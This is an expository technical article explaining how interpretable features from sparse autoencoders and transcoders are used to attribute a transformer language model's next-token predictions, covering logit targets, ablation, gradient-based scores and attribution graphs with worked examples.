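# Using interpretable features to explain next-token predictions in transformer language models

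## How a transformer predicts a token, and what a feature is

A language model such as Google's Gemma or Anthropic's Claude produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so the source code doesn't show why one token gets a higher probability than another. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain this from the network's internals. One of its methods, developed mostly between 2023 and 2025, splits the internal activity into units called features and traces them from the prompt to a single predicted token.

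Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, gave Gemma-2 2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model assigned a probability of 44.1 percent to "Austin", 7.7 percent to "not", 5.3 percent to "the", 4.1 percent to "Texas" and 3.6 percent to "Fort". An explanation of this prediction has to identify which parts of the context put "Austin" above the other tokens, and through what steps. "Dallas" and "capital" presumably matter. But the model might get from Dallas to Texas and from there to the Texan capital, or it might simply associate two Texan cities that often appear in the same text. Both routes lead to "Austin", so the output alone can't show which one the model used.

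### From the prompt to the probabilities

A transformer begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions. In slightly simplified notation, for the vector $x_t$ at position $t$:

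$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_t;\, x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

$$x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

Both steps add to the vector at a position without overwriting it. The vector is the sum of the original token vector and whatever each layer has added so far, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. The later sections rely on the vector being a sum, because we can split a sum into its terms and measure how much each one contributes.

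The terms $\text{attn}_h$ come from attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern), then adds a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The model computes its prediction from the last position, which in the Dallas prompt is the word "in". Anything "Dallas" contributes to the prediction "Austin" therefore has to reach that position through attention heads.

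Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. The simplest nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Gemma and Llama use a gated variant in which each neuron is the product of two projections of the vector. In both cases, the effect of one part of the input depends on the rest of the input, which is the main obstacle to tracing anything through the layer.

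Normalisation is a lesser obstacle. Before an attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size by dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. Each addition to the stream therefore slightly changes the weight of all the others. Tracing methods avoid this by fixing the divisor at its value on the prompt.

After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, or logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

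$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_a - \ell_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

In the Dallas example, the logit for "Austin" is higher than the logit for "Texas" by ln(0.441/0.041), or about 2.4, and higher than the logit for "not" by about 1.7. Logits are better suited to explanation than probabilities. In the standard design, a logit is a linear function of the residual stream if the divisor in the final normalization is held fixed, so each layer's contribution raises or lowers the logit by a definite amount. A token's probability also changes whenever an unrelated token's logit changes.

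### Why neurons make poor units

The model computes with neurons, but they can be hard to use in an explanation because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader learns very little from knowing that such a neuron was active on a prompt. Neurons like this are usually called polysemantic.

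The leading explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. A model could assign one concept to each of these directions and so represent more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts would interfere with one another somewhat. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that this helps only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one token, because otherwise the interference cancels the benefit.

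But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two contexts.

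A feature is a direction in the space of activations, with a number for how strongly it is present at a given token. The direction may coincide with one neuron or combine hundreds. A feature is meant to be readable, which a single neuron often is not. This definition assumes that models represent concepts as directions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists as a hypothesis separate from superposition. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

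### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers do not pick these directions by hand. They train a second, much simpler network to find them, and the commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few features:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

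Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature and determines how strongly that feature responds to $x$. The matching column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature puts back into the reconstruction. Written out, the original vector becomes

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that no feature accounts for. The model goes on using that part whether or not anybody can read it, so an honest trace has to carry it along as an unexplained input.

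The function $\sigma$ keeps most features at zero. ReLU does so by cutting off negative values. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, leaves values above it alone and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and discards the others. Training then minimises a sum of two terms, which Templeton and colleagues write as

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

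The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error and the right-hand term penalizes feature activity. The right-hand term includes the length of $d_i$ so that the network can't lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. Because this penalty grows with the strength of activations as well as the number of active features, it tends to shrink large activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by combining JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features, and TopK needs no sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a larger reconstruction error, and no single value is correct.

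A dictionary has far more features than the vector has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector. The sparsity requirement selects among them by favoring those with few active features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

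### Transcoders, and getting through an MLP layer

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how the next MLP layer transforms it. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how an earlier feature for Polish surnames affects some later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the earlier feature usually spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The standard shortcut is to multiply the earlier feature's activation by the slope of the later feature with respect to it. But that slope is calculated through the MLP layer and changes with every input. The result therefore applies only to this prompt, and the researcher can't tell from it whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames would still have it in another sentence.

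A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input of the MLP layer and learns to predict the output:

$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

Its features now stand in for the layer's computation. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, comes out as

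$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $w_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot w_j$ depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt, so it answers the general question about surnames that the slope could not. Strictly, what adds up in this way is the input to feature $j$ before $\sigma$ acts on it, and only once the normalisation divisor is fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe transcoder features as bridging over the MLP's nonlinearity, which is a fair picture of the gain and also of the price. With SAEs the model's own MLP layer still does the computing. With transcoders the trace runs through a substitute, which might reach a similar output by another road.

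Ameisen and colleagues used a larger design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. Training adds up the squared errors $\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$ over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

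$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

In this expression, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant that the researcher sets. Since tanh levels off, the penalty is hardly larger for a very strong feature than for a moderately strong one. Where several MLP layers in a row reinforce the same thing, separate transcoders need a new feature for it in each layer, which adds a long chain of near-duplicates to the trace. A CLT can represent it with one feature across all those layers. However, a CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for each layer and every layer it writes to. For the 17 MLP layers of the small model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, that makes 153 decoder matrices instead of 17.

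Transcoder features have less of an advantage over neurons than the early papers suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both align strongly with those of a single neuron. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score far lower, but the threshold still allows an angle of 45 degrees or so. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features supplied 57.9 percent of all feature activations at the 1B size and 82.8 percent at 27B. In early layers, few features matched a neuron. Neurons also scored about as well as transcoder features on a readability test when it used only their strongest activations, but they were harder to read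 at weaker ones. The claim that neurons are unreadable therefore holds for weak activity but is an overstatement for strongly active neurons in late layers.

### Active, present and used

Hanna and colleagues found features on the Dallas prompt that they labelled "Texas". Concluding from this that "the model thought of Texas and used it" conflates three statements that need different evidence.

Calling a feature active means only that its encoder gave it a number above zero. People or another language model write the feature's label, which may describe it poorly. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues report a feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" but responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

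Information is present in the activations if something can recover it from them, typically a probe, which is a simple classifier that a researcher trains for the purpose. No single unit has to represent the information. Shabalin and Piotrowski detected 1,500 two-word phrases from neuron activations with a mean score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the text that most strongly activated the selected neurons almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder features it did in 75.6 percent of cases. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues raised a related concern that a strong enough algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access. This is partly why they chose the SAE, whose encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer.

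A model uses a feature if changing the feature would change the output. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active on apostrophes and subtracted it from the residual stream. The logit of "s" fell more than any other, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to finish words like "let's". Templeton and colleagues test separately whether the concept is there when the feature is active and whether changing the feature changes behaviour. The first can easily be true without the second. The Dallas prompt is in English, and features for English text are very probably active throughout it, but "Austin" and "Texas" fit equally well in an English sentence, so these features should contribute almost nothing to the difference between the two logits.

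### How the method came about

In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published, within weeks of each other, the SAE results that started this line of work. Cunningham and colleagues used models of 70 and 410 million parameters, while Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that the technique also works on a production model. Dunefsky and colleagues brought transcoders into use the same year, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues connected CLT features into attribution graphs, diagrams that a later section covers. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, to study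 ten behaviours, mainly in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Other groups soon rebuilt the method. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer is an open-source library for computing the graphs and intervening on their features, and the non-profit EleutherAI released another. Anyone can trace a prompt in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, counted more than 7,000 graphs made there. The circuit-tracer team published transcoders for Llama-3.2 1B and for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and CLTs for a one-billion-parameter model and a two-billion-parameter model.

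The broadest public set of dictionaries is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025. According to McDougall and colleagues, it includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of the transcoders add a linear path from the MLP's input to its output. Only the two smallest models have CLTs, because the memory CLTs need grows with the square of the number of layers. When announcing the release, the team said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". Researchers outside the large laboratories can trace a prediction through a mid-sized open model using a separate transcoder for each layer, but CLTs, which produced the best-known traces, are public only for models of about two billion parameters or fewer.

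## Scoring features by their effect on one prediction

Several hundred features may be active at each token of a prompt, and most of them have little effect on the next-token prediction. A trace therefore starts by scoring each feature by how much it changed the prediction. Before computing the scores, a researcher has to choose a number to represent the prediction, usually the logit of the predicted token, its log-probability, or the difference between its logit and that of a chosen alternative.

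### Choosing the target

The plain logit is the simplest choice and the least satisfactory. If every logit rises by the same constant $c$, the probabilities stay exactly where they were:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_a+c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{\ell_a}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}=p_a$$

A feature that adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and 3 to every other logit doesn't affect what the model writes, but scoring it by the "Austin" logit alone would make it look important. Using the difference between two logits cancels the shared 3. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary also works, and Templeton and colleagues list it as an option.

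Log-probability ignores the constant too, but it makes a comparison that is easy to overlook. Suppose a feature changes each logit $\ell_j$ by a small amount $\Delta_j$. Then

$$\Delta \ln p_a \;\approx\; \sum_{j\neq a} p_j\,(\Delta_a-\Delta_j)$$

This is a weighted sum of logit differences, one for every other token in the vocabulary, with each token's probability as its weight. On the Dallas prompt, the weights add up to about 0.56, with about 0.35 coming from tokens outside the top five. The log-probability of "Austin" therefore mostly measures its advantage over many unlikely tokens. When the predicted token's probability is close to 1, the weights sum to almost zero, so every score based on small changes shrinks towards zero, however strongly the features support the token.

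The logit difference avoids both problems, but it requires choosing an alternative token, and the choice changes which features matter. On the Dallas prompt, if the alternative is "Texas", the important features should be those that favor a capital city over a state. If it is "not", features that favor any place name should score highly. If it is "Fort" (presumably the start of "Fort Worth"), features that only indicate a place in Texas should matter little, because both answers are in Texas. Templeton and colleagues saw this effect when they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a question about a state capital. With some alternatives, the top features were broadly about trivia questions or geography. They suspected that these features make the model more likely to name a city than to continue the sentence some other way.

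A logit difference can also mislead because it rises when a feature lowers the alternative token's logit, even if the predicted token's logit doesn't rise relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The log-probability doesn't have this problem. Repeating the measurement with a second alternative is an easy check, and an explanation should at least name the alternative token used.

### The direct score

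For features that act on the output without help from later layers, the score is ordinary arithmetic. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, $u_a$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $a$, and $s$ the divisor that the final normalisation used on this prompt. (Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, which we can absorb into $u_a$.) The logit of $a$ is $u_a\cdot x/s$, so

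$$\ell_a-\ell_b=\frac{(u_a-u_b)\cdot x}{s}$$

Now replace $x$ with its decomposition into features, $b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_a-\ell_b=\sum_i f_i\,\frac{d_i\cdot(u_a-u_b)}{s}\;+\;r$$

Each feature's contribution is its activation times a dot product that measures how far its decoder vector points towards one token and away from the other. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The remainder $r$ contains the decoder bias and the reconstruction error. If the dictionary belongs to an earlier layer, $r$ also contains whatever the later layers added.

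An invented example shows how a feature's score can differ from its activation. Three features are active at the last position, the dot products already include the division by $s$, and the remainder is 0.5.

| Feature | Activation | Dot product | Contribution | Odds without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.0 to 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 1 |
| C | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 14.9 to 1 |

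The contributions and the remainder add up to 0.4 + 1.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the model favours the first token over the second by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1. Feature A is the most active but has the smallest effect. Feature B has a quarter of A's activation, yet without it the model would favour the second token. Feature C works against the prediction, which a list of active features would not show. If a different alternative token gave A a dot product of 0.5, A would contribute 4.0 and have the largest effect, even with the same prompt and activations.

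The last column is calculated with the divisor $s$ held fixed. Removing a feature changes the length of $x$ and therefore $s$, but this rescales every logit difference by the same factor. The odds would be somewhat inaccurate, but B would still determine which token has the higher logit.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested whether this kind of arithmetic predicts actual effects. They projected each decoder vector onto the unembedding matrix to find the tokens each feature promotes, and kept the features whose top tokens formed a coherent group. Then they set 100 of these features per layer to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the logit of the feature's top token. In 88 to 100 percent of cases, the logit changed more than it did when they removed a control feature of similar size at the same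 position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence for the features they selected, but on average only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models they examined passed the selection. In Llama, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last.

The direct score leaves out a feature's indirect effects on the prediction. A feature at "Dallas" gets a direct score of zero even if the answer depends on it, because it isn't at the last position. The omission matters most for features in early layers. *reward-lens* (2026) compares direct contributions with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and reruns the model. Its models are reward models, which rate a text instead of predicting a token, but the arithmetic at the output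 is the same. In one 32-layer model, the three largest direct contributions came from the last three MLP layers, while the three largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two scores was never above 0.3, and it was negative in three of six comparisons. Each comparison used a single pair of texts, so the exact values mean little.

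### Counting what later layers do

Ablation includes the indirect effects in the most literal way. The researcher sets one feature to a baseline value, reruns the rest of the model and records how far the target falls. If $m$ is the target, $f$ the list of activations and $f_i^0$ the baseline for feature $i$, the score is

$$A_i = m(f)-m(f \text{ with } f_i \to f_i^0)$$

This means subtracting $(f_i-f_i^0)\,d_i$ from the residual stream and leaving the rest unchanged, including the reconstruction error. The baseline $f_i^0$ is usually zero, but it can also be the feature's average over a set of texts or its activation on a second prompt. Zero is a natural baseline for a feature that is inactive on most text, but setting a feature that is almost always active to zero gives the later layers an input unlike most of those they receive, which may account for part of the measured effect. *Whose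 Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that scores for whole circuits also change with the ablation method.

The cost is one forward pass for every active feature at every position. With 300 active features at each of 15 tokens, that comes to 4,500 runs to explain one word. (Ablation can also serve to test a hypothesis about a trace, which is a different use that a later section covers.)

The cheap substitute is the gradient, the slope of the target with respect to each activation:

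$$G_i=(f_i-f_i^0)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}=(f_i-f_i^0)\,\big(d_i\cdot\nabla_{x}m\big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the feature's own layer and position. One forward pass and one backward pass, as used to compute gradients in training, give $\nabla_x m$ at every layer and position. A dot product then gives each feature's score. Neel Nanda introduced this technique as attribution patching, with baselines from a second prompt, which require one more forward pass. With a baseline of zero, the score is the gradient times the activation. If no layers follow and the divisor $s$ stays fixed, $\nabla_x m$ equals $(u_a-u_b)/s$ and the score equals the direct score.

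The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while ablation measures the effect of removing it entirely. The two agree if the target responds linearly and can differ greatly if it doesn't. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and one feature supplies the whole difference between their scores, which is 6. The head gives the first position a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, about 0.998. Removing the feature lowers the weight by 0.498, to 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient score is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, more than thirty times too small. This is called saturation, because the weight is so close to its maximum that slightly reducing the feature barely changes it. The curve is just as flat at the other end, where the weight is close to 0. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large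 only once the score has changed by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the slope over a path from the baseline to the actual activations:

$$I_i=(f_i-f_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\big(f^0+t\,(f-f^0)\big)\,dt$$

In the attention example this gives 0.498, the correct answer. The scores of all features add up to $m(f)-m(f^0)$, the whole change in the target. In practice, a sum over points on the path, often around ten, approximates the integral, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that interpolates between the token vectors of two prompts instead of feature values. This version still scores all components at the same time, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

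Another version moves one component along the path and leaves the others at their actual values. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends this version and points out that the result equals the ablation effect, apart from the error introduced by using finitely many points. The method is therefore accurate, but it has no advantage over a single ablation, which gives the same number in one forward pass.

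Interactions between features cause trouble for all three scores. Take two features that are both at 1, with baselines of zero, and three ways in which the target could depend on them:

| Target | Gradient, each | Integrated gradients, each | Ablation, each | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1+f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\min(1,\,f_1+f_2)$: either is enough | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| $f_1 f_2$: both are necessary | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

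When either of two features is enough to produce a prediction, ablating only one has no effect. Both features therefore score zero, even though ablating them together removes the whole effect. When both are necessary, each one's score equals the full effect, so the scores add up to twice the real effect. Integrated gradients produce sensible totals in both cases, but they give the same scores to redundant features as to features that depend on each other. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ablate features in pairs, and 300 features make 44,850 pairs.

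### How accurate the gradient is

Recent comparisons of attribution patching with real patching give very different results, and much of the variation seems to depend on how large a piece of the model is scored. The gradient works well for single features. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, on a task called indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". The correlation between attribution patching and real patching was above 0.999 in both layers.

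In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the gradient's predictions with measured changes in the log-probability of the answer, using eleven tasks and four models of up to nine billion parameters. When they changed a feature slightly, the median ratio between the measured response and the prediction was 1.00 in every model. When they set single features to zero, the gradient predicted the correct direction in 91 to 97 percent of the cases with any effect. The predictions were less accurate for large changes, and at five times a feature's maximum activation, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

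Guo and colleagues also compared the gradient with a linear probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from a feature's activation. The probe correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17 to 35 percent of ablations. This comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which read only the last position. Many of the features were never active there, so the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. In a fairer comparison, they chose up to ten features per task with each of three methods (gradient, correlation and probe coefficient) and ablated each set on new prompts. The set chosen by gradient had the largest effect in every model and task.

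In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, although it altered the residual stream four times as much as zeroing the feature ranked 23rd. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the point but adds little evidence for it.

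Attribution patching can be a poor approximation of real patching for larger units. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *RelP* on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts and found a correlation of 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports correlations between −0.63 and +0.59 across five random seeds, three of them negative. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to robot-control models, the correlation was 0.946 for one model and 0.089 for another, a difference no one could have predicted from the method alone.

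The likeliest explanation for the contrast is the size of the change. A feature is usually a small part of the activation vector, and a straight line is a good approximation to a curve over a short distance. Replacing an entire MLP output moves the model much further. Zhang and Wang make the relationship precise. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the target, the error of the gradient estimate is

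$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta+\text{higher-order terms}$$

Doubling the change doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading part of the error. The measured curvature came mainly from the layers downstream. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A feature can therefore get a wrong score even if its own effect on the residual stream is perfectly linear.

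Zhang and Wang propose computing the second-order term and adding it to the estimate. They measure the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. For attention heads in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the gradient's error was 18 percent. Applying the correction in five steps reduced it to 3 percent, about the same as integrated gradients with ten points. The single-step correction is less reliable. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the gradient's error was 52 percent, and neither the five-step correction nor integrated gradients reduced it below 40 percent. This is unexpected because both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. Perhaps the target changes very abruptly along the path, or something other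 than curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

The correction is also hard to justify given the compute it requires. Zhang and Wang count at least two backward passes per component, while measuring the effect directly takes one forward pass. For a handful of doubtful features, ablation looks exact and less compute-intensive.

Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching, takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from rules that treat attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each nonlinearity as constants. This raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956, with smaller gains on attention outputs. Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to select SAE features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where it did about as well as integrated gradients with ten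 steps.

### Two predictions by Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied gradient scores and ablation to two individual predictions. They used the smallest of their middle-layer dictionaries, took a logit difference as the target, and set the baseline to zero. Normally they would shortlist features by gradient and ablate only those. For these two examples, they ablated every active feature, one feature and one position at a time, to compare the full rankings.

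The first prompt was `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`, and the target was the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". The same two features scored highest under both ablation and attribution. One responds to people who need or want to be alone, and the other responds to sadness. Templeton and colleagues infer that the model has partly computed John's mood by halfway through the network, and that later layers still use what he said.

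Ranking the features by average activation gave a less useful list. Several of the most active features responded to the marker at the start of the text. Among the rest, the top feature was again the one for wanting to be alone, but the next two responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Those two features accurately describe the prompt's wording but explain little about the choice between "sad" and "happy".

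To complete the second prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model has to get from the player to his team or city, from there to California, and from California to Sacramento. The alternative was "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution scores, in a slightly different order.

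Few people would have found these features by looking at activations, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were in the top ten by attribution and three by activation. Over all active features on the two prompts, the correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation. The 0.81 is well below the near-perfect agreement in GPT-2 Small. This may be because Sonnet is a much larger model, or because setting a feature to zero is a bigger change than swapping two names, but two prompts are too few to tell.

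High-scoring features might be about basketball or California in general, with no particular role in finding the capital. To check this, Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, to which the model should answer "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to find the state and its capital.

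Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the top features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no steps in between. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, the only layer their dictionary covers. Even in the Bryant example, features in the same layer can't feed into one another, so the scores show that the Lakers and California features both helped to produce "Sacramento", but not whether the model went from the team to the state. Finding that out requires scores for the connections between features in different layers.

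## Following features back to the words of the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues compute the connections between features in different layers and represent them in an attribution graph, which covers one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, error terms for what the features leave unexplained, and the most likely output tokens. Each edge has a weight that measures how much one node directly contributed to another. A reader can start at the predicted token and follow the edges with the largest weights back through earlier layers to words in the prompt.

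### Turning the model into a sum

Contributions add up only where a model is linear, and a transformer has three nonlinear parts: the MLP layers, the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. Ameisen and colleagues remove all three sources of nonlinearity for the prompt they study.

They first build the replacement model by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs perfectly, and each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers, so small errors can grow. To correct for this, they run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position, and add these differences back as constants. Finally, they fix every attention weight and normalisation divisor at its value in the original run.

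This corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on the chosen prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so even a badly trained transcoder would achieve it, with most of each MLP output coming from these constants. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. A later section covers how large the drift is.

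Now take one feature $t$ in this model. Its input before the threshold, $h_t$, is the dot product of its encoder vector $w_t$ with the residual stream at its layer and position. That stream is the token's own vector plus the attention and MLP outputs. Each MLP output is now a sum of decoder vectors, scaled by their features' activations, plus an error. Each attention output is a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from this position and earlier ones, and the weights no longer change. Those vectors are themselves sums of the same kind, so we can keep substituting until only token vectors, decoder vectors and errors remain. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, which gives

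$$h_t=\sum_s c_{s\to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over the tokens, active features and errors in earlier layers, at the same or earlier positions, and $c_{s\to t}$ is the edge from $s$ to $t$. A transcoder with an encoder bias adds a constant.

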